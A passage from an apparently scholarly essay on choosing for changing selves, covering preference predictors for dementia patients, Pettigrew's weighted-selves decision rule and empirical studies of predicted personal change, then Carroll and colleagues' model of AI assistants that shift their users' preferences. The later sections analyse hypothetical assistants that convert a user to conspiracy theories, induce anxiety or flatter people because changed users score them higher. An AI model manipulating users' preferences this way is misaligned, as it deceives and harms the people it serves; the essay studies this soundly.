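Evidence about language models comes mostly from outside medicine. Earp and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and had a model answer survey questions on their behalf. The model matched their answers about 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. This figure is relative to people's own consistency, so it isn't directly comparable with the accuracy of surrogates, though Earp and colleagues compare the two. If people repeat 80 per cent of their answers, for example,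 the model is right about 68 per cent of the time, which is the same as the surrogates' figure. Marchegiani adds that the researchers did no fine-tuning and instead gave the model each person's whole transcript when it answered, so the result is weak evidence for the P4. In one of the studies in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), language models built to imitate particular people predicted fewer than 60 per cent of those people's individual choices.

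Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) report in *Patient preference predictors revisited* that no hospital had adopted a preference predictor by October 2025. They blame the design more than the technology. They argue that developers have tried to copy advance directives, producing a few general preferences for every situation, when intensive-care teams need help with particular decisions that change with the patient's condition.

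Better accuracy would not remove the conflict between the earlier and later Margo. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably, and notes that a model might capture a patient's preferences about her future condition but not the future person's preferences. Suppose a P4 predicts the earlier Margo's answer to a yes-or-no question correctly 85 per cent of the time, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the later Margo would answer differently. If the model's errors are unrelated to her changes of mind, the probability that it matches the later Margo's answer is (0.85 × 0.7) + (0.15 × 0.3) = 0.64. Even a perfect model of the earlier Margo would match the later Margo's answer only 70 per cent of the time.

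Her carers could collect better evidence about the later Margo by keeping dated notes of what she enjoys, refuses and seems to care about. Earp and colleagues think doctors should ask about such attitudes, both as clues to the patient's earlier preferences and because they may deserve weight in themselves. If the notes are only clues, Margo's delight in her painting matters only as evidence of what the signer would have wanted. The signer had already considered a contented old age with dementia and refused it.

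## A career choice that changes the chooser's values

Margo's dementia changed what she cared about, and no one chose that change. People also make choices that they expect to change their values, such as joining a religion, entering a profession or having a child. Someone facing such a choice can foresee two sets of preferences, and her decision will affect which set she ends up with.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes a woman called Aneri who can train as a police officer or work as a conservation officer for her local council. She values conformity a little more than self-direction. The conservation job leaves some room for self-direction and police work leaves very little, so with her present values she would find police work frustrating. But people tend to take on values that suit their jobs. Aneri expects that police training would make her value conformity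 more, and that police work would then suit her slightly better than conservation work suits her now.

The officer Aneri might become would have her body, her memories and most of her character, so every major account of identity implies that the officer would be her. But she has no rule for deciding which stage of her life should provide the values for judging her choice.

### Why expected utility gives no answer

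In orthodox decision theory, Aneri scores an option by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. She then picks the option with the highest score. The calculation needs a utility function. Aneri's current one favours conservation, but she may later have one that favours the police. The theory gives a definite answer for each function but doesn't specify which she should use.

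Edna Ullmann-Margalit, an Israeli philosopher, argued in 2006 that some choices of this kind fall outside the usual standards of rationality. She called them big decisions. They change the chooser's later beliefs and desires, she cannot undo them, she knows both of these things when she chooses, and the option she rejected goes on mattering to her. Ullmann-Margalit had heard of a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become as boring as his friends with children. He eventually had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. She called the man before and after "Old Person" and "New Person", and saw no neutral set of preferences by which to judge his choice. (Her labels need not mean that one man replaced another.)

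The American philosopher L. A. Paul added a problem about knowledge in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences are *epistemically* transformative, meaning that nobody can know what they are like without having them. Others are *personally* transformative, meaning that they change what a person values. Parenthood is often both. Paul argued that someone who has never been a parent can't work out the utility of being one by imagining it, so she can't calculate whether to become one. She could instead ask whether she wants to find out what that life is like and who she would become.

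Pettigrew answers that someone deciding whether to become a parent can treat her future utilities as uncertain, like other facts she doesn't know. If half of the parents who were once like her would score parenthood at 10 and the other half at −2, her expected score is 4. Paul objects that choosing this way is inauthentic, because the decision would rest on statistics about strangers rather than on the chooser's own view of her life. This objection seems weaker for Aneri, since a sensible applicant would ask serving officers how the job had changed them.

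Agnes Callard, another American philosopher, doubts that a single decision is the right thing to study. In *Aspiration* (2018) she argues that people usually acquire values gradually and by trying to. A student who takes a music class in order to love music already has a faint grasp of why music is worth loving, and she works towards a better one. Her reason for taking the class depends on a value she can't yet fully appreciate. This describes many parents and musicians well, but it doesn't fit Aneri, who expects to become more conformist and doesn't want to. Single decisions also still matter on Callard's account, because even the music student has to decide whether to enrol.

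### Pettigrew's weighted sum

Pettigrew proposes that Aneri treat herself as a group. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for changing selves I*, a short summary of the book, describes a person facing such a choice as a "corporate entity" made up of selves with different values. For each state *s* that might result from an option *a*, she first combines the utilities of her selves:

*U*ₛ(*a*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*a*)

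She then takes the expected value of the result:

*V*(*a*) = Σₛ *P*ₐ(*s*) × *U*ₛ(*a*)

The terms mean the following:

- *s* is a complete description of how things might go, including what Aneri values at each time from 1 to *n*.
- *P*ₐ(*s*) is how probable she now thinks *s* is, supposing that she chooses *a*.
- *u*ᵢ(*a*) is the utility that her self at time *i* in that state assigns to the outcome of choosing *a*.
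- *w*ᵢ is the weight of that self. The weights in each state are at least zero and add up to one, and they may differ between states.

The calculation uses only Aneri's present beliefs, although her selves may disagree about facts as well as values. Pettigrew compares her to someone who chooses on behalf of a group. The other members can complain if that person relies only on her own values. But they all want accurate beliefs, so they can't complain that she relies on her own beliefs if she has taken account of what they know.

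He gives Aneri these utilities:

| | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| If she joins the police | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| If she takes the conservation job | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If she is sure how her values will develop, the choice depends entirely on the weights.

| Weights (past, present, future) | Police | Conservation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 3 | 5 | Conservation |
| 0, ¾, ¼ | 4.75 | 5 | Conservation |
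| 0, ½, ½ | 6.5 | 5 | Police |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 5.33 | 5 | Police |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 4.4 | 5 | Conservation |

When the past has no weight, the choice flips when the present self's weight is 5/7, or about 0.71. Now suppose she weights present and future equally but thinks the training might not change her values, in which case police work would score only 3. If *p* is the probability that her values change, police work has an expected score of 6.5*p* + 3(1 − *p*), and she should join only if *p* is above 4/7.

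The future police officer would give the conservation job a score of only 1, but the calculation doesn't include that score because she never exists if Aneri takes the conservation job.

A more technical objection, which Pettigrew takes from Hild, is that the result can depend on how finely Aneri describes the outcomes. Suppose every recruit gets either a desk job or a street patrol, with equal probability, and before learning which, each comes to want the posting she won't get. She scores the posting she wants at 10 and the other at 0. The future officer would score police work in general at 5, because she thinks she has an even chance of either posting. But if Aneri lists the postings as separate outcomes, the future officer in each one scores it at 0. Pettigrew's remedy is to describe outcomes so finely that no further detail would change the score that any past, present or possible future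 self gives them. Here that means using the zeros. This removes the ambiguity, but it requires Aneri to foresee everything she might ever care about.

### Putting the selves on one scale

A utility function represents only the order of the options and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, so its zero and unit are arbitrary. If Aneri doubled all the future police officer's numbers, they would represent the same preferences. But the officer would then score police work at 20, and Aneri should join unless her present self had more than 15/17 of the weight, or about 0.88. The weights therefore have no meaning until she puts both selves' utilities on a common scale.

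Economists have the same problem when they compare different people, and Pettigrew considers several of their solutions. One is to give everybody's worst outcome a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. He objects with the example of Michael, who keeps imagining worse ways his life could go. Each new worst outcome becomes the 0 and raises the utility of everything between it and the best, so Michael would value a lemon ice cream more just because he had imagined a worse torture. The economist John Harsanyi relied on empathy instead, asking whether it would be better to be one person in one situation or another person in another. But people may be unable to empathise with their transformed future selves.

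Another possibility is to find something that Aneri will value equally before and after, such as chocolate ice cream, but an outcome includes everything she cares about. If she is a police officer eating chocolate ice cream, her score for that outcome will rise when she comes to like police work. At most, the *gap* between chocolate and vanilla stays the same, which fixes the unit of the future scale but not its zero. A committee with fixed members wouldn't need a common zero, because moving one member's zero would change every option's score by the same amount. Aneri does need one, because each option produces a different future self, and moving the police officer's zero would change only the score for joining the police.

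Pettigrew's own solution equates a change in how much Aneri values a job over time with a gap between two of her present scores. Suppose she now scores police work at 3 and unemployment at −4, a gap of 7. If she judges that police work will rise in her estimation by that much, her score for it as a future officer is 3 + 7 = 10. A second comparison settles the rest of the scale. Suppose she now scores conservation at 5 and a research job at 9, a gap of 4. If conservation will fall in her estimation by that much, her score for it as an officer is 5 − 4 = 1.

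Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to expect people to compare differences in this way, and doing so does seem easier than judging the absolute strength of a desire. But a woman who has already become a police officer is in the best position to make the comparison, and Aneri has to choose before she becomes one.

### Present, future and possible selves

In *Prudence* (1980), Phillip Bricker argued that we should judge whether someone was prudent by his own concept of the good, and then noted that people's values change throughout their lives. Aneri could respond by using only her present values and taking the conservation job. This needn't be short-sighted, since she can care now about what her later selves will want. Some decision theorists would add that her present utilities already include all such concern, because they treat utilities as a summary of her preferences. Pettigrew instead thinks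 that utilities measure the strength of her desires and that her preferences follow from them, so it remains an open question how much she should defer to her later desires.

The British philosopher R. M. Hare distinguished three kinds of preference. Pettigrew's character Erik can illustrate them. If Erik pays £50 extra into his pension this month, he will get a free trip to a theme park full of frightening rides when he is ninety. His wish to go on a ride today is a *now-for-now* preference. If he also wants his ninety-year-old self to go on one, whatever that self feels about it, he has a *now-for-then* preference. At ninety he will probably have a *then-for-then* preference to stay at home. Hare held that prudence requires us to satisfy now-for-now and then-for-then preferences as far as possible, and to disregard now-for-then ones. On this view, Erik should keep his £50, and Ana, who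 at thirty wants a farmhouse for her old age, should get the city flat she will prefer at seventy.

Hare's view is attractive for rides and houses, but it gives no weight to the Russian landowner's ideals, since the landowner's wish that the peasants should have the land in twenty years is a now-for-then preference. The view also doesn't settle Aneri's choice by itself, because her then-for-then preferences will favour police work if she joins the police and conservation if she doesn't.

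Sometimes each choice would make a person wish she had made the other. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, imagines that if you marry you will prefer to be single, and that if you stay single you will prefer to be married. Suppose the scores are as follows:

| | Married life | Single life |
|---|---|---|
| You, if you marry | 5 | 7 |
| You, if you stay single | 8 | 3 |

Bykvist holds that your opinion of a life matters only if it is the opinion you have while living that life. On his view, you should ignore the 7 and the 8, compare the 5 with the 3, and marry, even though you will then wish you hadn't. The same test helps when each choice would make a person glad she had made it. Pettigrew describes a woman, Deborah, who has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she conceives now, she will love that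 child and be glad she didn't wait, but if she waits three months, she will love a healthy child, presumably just as much. Her later gladness is therefore no reason to conceive now, and on Bykvist's test she should ask which life she would value more while living it.

Bykvist's test favours the police for Aneri by 10 to 5. It would also favour a cult she finds repellent, as long as membership would make her ecstatic. If she scores life in the cult at 0 now but would score it at 20 as a member, the test recommends joining by 20 to 5. Pettigrew's sum gives her present horror some weight, but at equal weights joining still comes out ahead by 10 to 5, and the sum favours refusing only if her present self has more than three quarters of the weight. The same weakness affects a well-known test for government "nudges", which asks whether the people nudged would judge themselves better off. Pettigrew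 (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses the worry that they may approve afterwards only because the nudge changed their values. An AI assistant able to change Aneri's values could exploit the same weakness.

### Whether past desires count

In Pettigrew's example, Blandine wanted for years to be a musician, but she has recently lost all interest in music and wants to study particle physics. On the same day, a band invites her to join and a university offers her a place. It seems obvious that she should study physics. Richard Brandt, an American philosopher, made a similar point in 1979 about a six-year-old boy who decides to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. By fifty he no longer enjoys roller coasters, and nobody thinks he has any reason to go.

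One explanation is that such desires are conditional on their lasting, since the boy wants the ride because he assumes he will enjoy it. Parfit described a desire without this condition. When he was young, he wanted to be a poet even if he later stopped wanting to. If later desires can count before they exist, it isn't obvious why earlier ones should stop counting entirely once they are gone. Brandt also described a sceptic who wants no priest at his deathbed for most of his life but weakens at the end and asks for one, and some people would hesitate to call the priest.

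However, counting every year equally gives strange results. Suppose Blandine wanted to be a musician for fifteen years, and that each year she scores her favourite career at 10 and the other at 2. If she expects to prefer physics for another twenty years, physics wins by 230 to 190. If she has only ten years left, music wins by 170 to 130. Her abandoned ambition would therefore carry more relative weight the less time she had left to live.

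A more plausible reason to count past selves is that they sometimes made sacrifices for the present one. Pettigrew thinks a person who benefited from these sacrifices can owe the earlier self some consideration, as heirs might owe something to a grandmother who went without for their sake. This would explain why a lifelong project has a stronger claim than a childhood whim. Blandine would owe her younger self very little unless those years of practice are helping her now.

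In *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023) consider rules that favour the present self, the first self, or the majority of selves, as when 51 selves prefer one thing and 49 another. They call all these rules arbitrary without an account of what makes the selves one individual, and argue that economists should settle that question first. They are right that the preferences of somebody else's selves shouldn't count. But Aneri and Blandine are hard cases even though nobody doubts that each remains the same person, so a criterion of identity would not be enough to decide how much weight each self's preferences should get.

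### Weights that follow connectedness

Parfit thought it could be rational to care less about one's distant future because one is less connected to it. Aneri could follow him by taking a weighted average of her present and future selves' scores, with a weight of 1 for her present self and *c* for her future self, where *c* is her connectedness to that self. Police work then scores (3 + 10*c*) ÷ (1 + *c*), which is more than 5 when *c* is above 0.4. UCLA Anderson Review reported a 2016 survey in which nearly 6,400 Americans rated their connectedness to their future selves at 68 out of 100 on average. At that level, or *c* = 0.68, Aneri would join the police, although someone who expected training to change her values would presumably give a lower figure.

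Under this rule, the more an option changes a person, the less her future self's satisfaction counts in its favor. That helps protect against the cult, but it also counts against changes people want. Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, values only seriousness and would like to value it slightly less. If he spends time with his friend Gail, his values will become more like hers, but weighting by connectedness would discount the preferences of the self he hopes to become.

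*Psychological Connectedness and Intertemporal Choice* (Bartels and Rips, 2010) tested whether people actually discount their futures in this way. Bartels and Rips asked 39 students at Northwestern University to rate, from 0 to 100, how similar they expected to be to their present selves in 1, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 years. The students also named sums of money that they would value equally at different times. If a student valued $180 in one year as much as $240 in five, then for that student money kept (180 ÷ 240)^¼, or 93 per cent, of its value each year. For each student, Bartels and Rips correlated these yearly rates with the expected drop in similarity over the same intervals. The median correlation was −0.65, so students tended to be more impatient over periods in which they expected to change more.

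In 2003, Shane Frederick compared different people over the same delay to see whether those who felt closer to their future selves were more patient, and found almost no link. Bartels and Rips also found mostly weak correlations when they made this comparison with their own data, but when they applied their own method to Frederick's data, they found a median correlation of −0.91. An assistant therefore couldn't infer from these results that a user who reports high connectedness is more patient than one who reports less.

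Bartels and Rips acknowledge a weakness in the correlations within each person. Both connectedness and impatience change fastest in the first few years, so anything else with that pattern, such as the way people perceive time, would correlate with impatience too. A second study, of 28 students, found smaller median correlations of −0.36 to −0.45 for money and for good days at work. The other three studies were better designed to separate connectedness from time. Participants read about characters who went through life-changing events, such as a religious conversion, at different points in their lives, and preferred the characters to receive benefits before the change and burdens after it.

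Bartels and Urminsky (2011), in *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, reported that lowering people's sense of continuity with their future selves made them less patient. However, FORRT's replication database lists a failed attempt in 2026 to repeat a related result from their 2015 paper, *To Know and to Care*. In the replication, people were less willing to buy something when reminded what else they could do with the money, but this effect did not depend on how connected they felt to their future selves. A thesis from Bonn, *Continuity with Future Selves in Delinquent, Financial, and Health-Related Decision Making*, also found that short writing tasks did not reliably change how people thought about the future. Even a robust effect would show only that people give the future less weight when they feel less connected to their future selves, and they might be wrong to do so.

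### How well people foresee their own changes

Every rule that counts future selves depends on predicting what those selves will want. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, tested such predictions with more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of them recruited through a French television show's website. Some participants predicted how much they would change over the next ten years, and others reported how much they had changed over the last ten. The researchers compared people of each age with people ten years older, so that 18-year-olds' predictions and 28-year-olds' memories covered the same decade of life.

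| Subject | Participants | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | 7,519 | Less change predicted than remembered |
| Core values | 2,717 | Less change predicted than remembered |
| Favourite music, food, holiday and hobby, and best friend | 7,130 | Less change predicted than remembered |
| Price of a concert | 170 | $129 for today's favourite band in ten years, $80 for a former favourite now |

The concert result suggests that the mistake can cost people money, since participants would pay 61 per cent more to see a current favourite perform in the future than to see an old favourite perform now.

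Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on people's memories of themselves. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly anticipated this by using a separate American survey that measured the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. On an index where higher numbers mean less change, actual change in that survey scored 0.52, while remembered change in their own sample scored 0.51 and predicted change scored 0.65. This suggests that people's predictions were less accurate than their memories, but the two samples came from different countries and answered different questionnaires.

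The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg also objected, as Berreby reported at the time, that someone can expect to change without being able to say how. If each of five favourites has a 30 per cent chance of changing, "the same" is the best guess for each, although there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one will change. This is a good objection to the study of favourites. But the same gap appeared in a follow-up in which 1,163 people simply said how much they had changed "as a person" or would change, and the objection has less force there.

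Studies that follow the same people over time avoid the problem of memory. In 2019 Harris and Busseri used the American survey to argue that most people predict their future life satisfaction accurately or expect too much change. In *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (2020), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson replied that Harris and Busseri had looked at averages, which stay flat if some people become happier and others less happy. Among 3,909 individuals, they found that people underestimated how much their satisfaction would change, but only by about 0.15 points. Some of that gap may be noise. A person who wavers between 7 and 8 can give a different rating ten years later even if her satisfaction hasn't changed, but this wavering is less likely to separate her prediction from her first rating because she makes both in the same sitting.

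Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, followed 155 students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. On average, the students underestimated both how much they would change and how much they had changed. They were worst at predicting decline. In the year-long group, students whose personality ratings fell had predicted a rise of 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, but their ratings fell by 12.3. Those whose ratings rose had predicted a rise of 7.7 points, and their ratings rose by 13.1.

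If Aneri makes the same mistake, she might predict that she would score police work at 6 after training when the true figure is 10. She would then join only if her present self had less than a third of the weight, instead of less than five sevenths. She might do better to ask how much other recruits change. *Forever young* (2024) found that children aged 4 to 11 also expect to change less than they already have, but the pattern disappears when they are asked about other people.

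## An assistant that changes its user's preferences

An AI assistant could change its user's preferences because the new ones are easier to satisfy. Aneri also expected police training to change her values, but nobody designed that training to make her easier to satisfy. Suppose developers train an assistant to maximise the future satisfaction of Alice, who once asked it to refuse her fast food. In training, the assistant may learn that soothing her worries about her health raises her satisfaction more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it, which would have horrified her when she gave the instruction. Carroll and colleagues built their formal model for cases like this, in which the assistant's actions influence its user's later preferences.

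### One reward function for each state of mind

The model extends the *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical description of a system that makes a series of choices. An ordinary Markov decision process has four parts:

- *S* is the set of states the world can be in.
- *A* is the set of actions the system can take.
- *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the world moves to state *s*′ if the system takes action *a* in state *s*.
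- *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the reward, a number for how good that step was.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, the *horizon* (*H*). The reward function stays the same throughout, so using it to represent a user's preferences means assuming that they don't change during those steps.

The *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process* (DR-MDP) drops this assumption. It adds a set Θ of the user's possible *cognitive states*. A cognitive state, θ, includes anything about her that affects how she evaluates the assistant's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, *R*_θ. The transition function becomes *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), so an action can change the user as well as the world.

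One step can therefore have several scores. If the assistant orders a burger, the Alice who gave the instruction, the Alice who is hungry now and the Alice who wakes up tomorrow may all score the order differently. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best under the reward function of every cognitive state the user could reach. The designer then has to decide which reward functions count, the same question that arises in the evaluating stage.

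A seemingly simpler approach is to treat the user's state of mind as part of the state of the world and write one large reward function that depends on it. The most straightforward version scores each step by the user's state of mind at that step, which is only one of the possible choices. Carroll and colleagues also prove that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent a designer's choice of how to score a whole history, provided that its states record everything that has happened so far. The extra notation therefore doesn't solve anything by itself, but it lets a designer write the options down and compare them.

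### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob uses an AI system that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows him the theories, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he goes back to his natural, sceptical state. His rewards are as follows:

| | The AI does nothing | The AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as a sceptic | 10 | −100 |
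| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

As a sceptic, Bob wants the AI never to show him such things, even if he became a believer. As a believer, he wants the AI always to show them to him, even if he lapsed. No policy is best according to both sets of preferences, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the designer scores each step using Bob's cognitive state at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this *real-time reward*. It sounds reasonable because the person living through a moment seems the right judge of it. Showing Bob the theories at every step scores −100 at the first step, while he is still a sceptic, and 100 at each later step. The total over *H* steps is −100 + 100(*H* − 1), compared with 10*H* for doing nothing.

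| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always show him the theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

Over a horizon of three or more steps, the best policy turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If Bob, as a sceptic, objected more strongly, so that his first exposure reduced the reward by 1,000 points instead of 100, the best policy would still influence him over a horizon of thirteen or more steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions, no chance events and an irreversible change. If the assistant can get a higher average reward after changing the user than it ever could without changing her, the best policy over a long enough horizon is to change her.

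If the sceptical Bob may raise his numbers when the horizon is longer to get the outcome he wants, the conspiracy theorist may raise his too, and each would always have a reason to go higher than the other.

A bolder defence is that Bob really would be better off as a believer, if the numbers are right. This requires the two sets of numbers to be on one scale, which was also the difficulty in Aneri's case. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which the case for influence depends entirely on the scale. A user starts in a state where inaction scores 5 and influence scores 0. Influence moves her to a state where inaction scores 25 and influence scores 20. In both states, she prefers inaction by 5 points. Yet over ten steps, inaction totals 50, while influencing her at the first nine steps and stopping at the last totals 185. Subtracting 20 from both of her later scores would not change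 her preferences, but it would remove any reason to influence her. It is hard to believe that the choice of zero point could justify an assistant in overriding a preference she holds in both states.

Some recommender systems come close to this objective. They learn by trial and error to maximise clicks or viewing over time, and each click comes from the user as she is at that moment.

The designer could instead score every step by Bob's preferences at the start, which Carroll and colleagues call *initial reward*. If Bob starts as a sceptic, the AI leaves him alone. But if developers first measure his preferences when he is already a conspiracy theorist, the highest-scoring policy is to keep him one. If he drifted back to scepticism, the AI would work to convert him again, because it would still be scoring outcomes by his old preferences. Measuring his preferences again every few months might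 not help, since he will report the same ones each time if the AI has kept them from changing. Lock-in meant ignoring a change of mind in the case of the Russian landowner, but here the assistant can prevent or reverse the change.

### Derek, who wants to be a poet

Even initial reward can give an assistant a reason to move a user away from his present preferences. Derek's case, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, is an example. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry won't make him happy. He isn't doing anything about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to start. If he becomes a poet, he will come to hate the life.

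To satisfy Derek's initial preferences, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there. Each step as a poet scores −10 by the preferences he has by then, so twenty steps total −200. The outcome still counts as a success by his initial preferences, which the assistant uses. The change in his preferences is a side effect of the outcome he initially ranked highest, and the assistant gets no credit for the change itself.

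In another of their cases, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant that serves his initial goal should therefore make him anxious about dehydration until he believes he needs three. He will then drink two, as he originally wanted, but he will rate his situation at −5, down from −1.

Charlie's case seems clearly bad, because he wanted to drink more water and not to worry about it. Derek's case is less clear. Carroll and colleagues count pushing him as undesirable, but he wanted to be a poet even at the cost of his happiness, and some people would admire a friend who held him to it. Both cases show that nobody can prevent an AI from changing its user just by fixing the preferences it serves.

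### Eight ways to score a life

To say that an AI has influenced someone, we need to know how he would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with one of inaction, in which the AI does nothing at every step. A policy influences the user if it makes any sequence of his cognitive states more or less likely than it would be under inaction. This definition covers side effects as well as deliberate persuasion. It assumes that inaction is well defined, which is doubtful for a news feed that has to show something.

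They then compare eight objectives. The middle columns give the best policy for Bob when he starts as a sceptic and for Derek when he starts out longing to be a poet.

| Objective | Evaluating stage | Bob | Derek | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at each step | Convert him | Leave him alone | Favours turning users into people who are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The user at the end | Convert him | Push him into poetry until the last step | Ignores all earlier objections to being changed |
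| Initial reward | The user at the start | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Causes lock-in, and can make him miserable later |
| Natural shifts reward | The user as he would have been at each step without the AI | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Can't help him improve on his natural course, and may still push him off it |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each step, but the AI must not alter how he changes | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Often permits little beyond inaction |
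| Myopic reward | The user now, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Makes the AI less capable, and one step can be enough to influence him |
| Privileged reward | One state that the designer selects | Depends on the state | Depends on the state | The designer has to know which state is the right one |
| ParetoUD | Every state he could reach, each with a veto | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Often permits only inaction |

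Final reward is worse for Bob than real-time reward, because it favours converting him even when the horizon is a single step. If the AI shows him the theories once, he is already a believer when he judges the result, and he scores it at 100. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer. People judge an answer after reading it, so a model can gain by flattering or misleading them, and chatbots do flatter people. The comparison is loose, since it treats every word of an answer as a step that might alter the reader's preferences. If the whole answer counted as one step, the same training would be myopic.

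Shortening the AI's planning horizon is an obvious way to stop it from making its user more agreeable for the sake of later reward. This works for Bob but fails for clickbait, because a sensational headline is rewarded at once and disillusions readers only later. An AI that looks only one step ahead will choose the headline, while one that looks further won't. It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system looks. In 2016 YouTube's recommender picked each video by its predicted effect on how long the user would keep watching in that session. Carroll and colleagues show, for a simplified version, that repeatedly retraining such a system on its own results leads to the policy that long-range planning would have found, provided its predictions are accurate enough.

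No objective in the table is right for every case, and Diana's case gives a reason to doubt that a ninth would do better. Diana is lying on the couch, tired. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which she doesn't want, or do nothing. Once a nudge has energised her, she is glad of it and wants more. Her rewards and transitions are the same as Bob's, except that the state called "conspiracy theorist" is now called "energised". Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no formula that depends only on the rewards and transitions can produce both results.

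A critic can answer that the numbers must be incomplete, because a good description of the two cases would include whatever makes them different. That is surely right in principle, but the designer would then have to identify the difference and measure it in every case the assistant might meet, which is the problem the formula was supposed to solve.

### A veto for every state of mind

ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, avoids having to say which influence is good. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if every cognitive state the user could reach scores it at least as highly as inaction:

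*EU*_θ(π) ≥ *EU*_θ(π_inaction) for every θ in Θ

*EU*_θ(π) is the policy's expected total reward when the reward function of θ scores every step. ParetoUD picks a policy that passes this test, chosen so that any other passing policy that is better for one state is worse for another. The test never compares one state's expected rewards with another's, so it needs no common scale. It generalises Pettigrew's suggested rule that people must approve of a nudge both before and after it.

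The rule works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI could persuade Taylor to take up either career. Taylor as a cook and Taylor as a teacher would disagree about which career is better, but both would agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided is the worst result. The AI may therefore encourage either choice, though the rule doesn't determine which.

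Bob's selves have no such common ground. Over ten steps, his sceptical self gives inaction a score of 100, but gives −10 to any policy in which the AI shows him conspiracy theories even once. He vetoes every such policy, which leaves only inaction. Diana's tired self likewise vetoes the nudge. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule will often permit only inaction, and suggest that a designer who finds this should reconsider whether to build the system at all.

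The veto also extends to every state that the AI could produce, including states it never will. Suppose a pupil loves algebra, but a tutoring system could make her hate it so much that she would prefer no lessons to any lesson. She would lose her lessons because of a preference she will never have. The more ways a system has of changing people, the more vetoes it faces, so a very persuasive tutor might be allowed to do less than a less persuasive one. This protects well against manipulation, but it would also rule out much of what people want a tutor for.

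Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept that an assistant will often do nothing or make contestable judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic about the second option, because people help their friends acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

### One user throughout

The model has a symbol for Bob's cognitive state but none for Bob himself. The state changes from step to step, and each new state automatically counts as his. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) accordingly describes Carroll and colleagues as modelling a single user's evolving preferences, then turns to populations.

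This assumption is harmless in Bob's case because every major account of identity implies that the sceptic and the believer are the same man. But when illness destroys Ana's memories and character at fifty, the model would treat the loss as another change in θ, and real-time reward would keep adding up the scores of the woman who left the hospital even if she was no longer Ana. The model also cannot represent Bea and Cleo as two successors with separate states of mind. If an assistant could replace a discontented user with a contented stranger, the model would treat the replacement as a very successful change in one user's preferences, unless the designer had ruled this out.

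Carroll and colleagues suggest a way to learn the model from data that relies even less on personal identity. They would pool observations of many people, assuming that two people in the same cognitive state evaluate things alike and are equally likely to change in any given way. An AI could then predict Bob's life as a conspiracy theorist from the lives of strangers who had already become conspiracy theorists. Pettigrew gives prospective parents similar advice, and both proposals are open to the objection that the evidence is about other people.

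A designer could instead treat the stages of one life as separate claimants. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) describes an assistant that books restaurants for a group of friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, it counts how many each friend has had so far at a favourite kind of restaurant, and it multiplies all the counts together. With two friends and twenty dinners, if the assistant divides every ten dinners equally, the counts are 5 and 5 at the first check and 10 and 10 at the second, and the score is 5 × 5 × 10 × 10 = 2,500. If it gives one friend the first ten dinners and the other the next ten, both still finish with 10, but the score is 10 × 0 × 10 × 10 = 0. The friend who went without early on can't make up for it later, because the score treats her earlier self as a separate person with her own claim. This is a strange way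 to think about dinners, but it would give the sceptical Bob a claim that the believer's satisfaction could not outweigh.

### Which changes are legitimate

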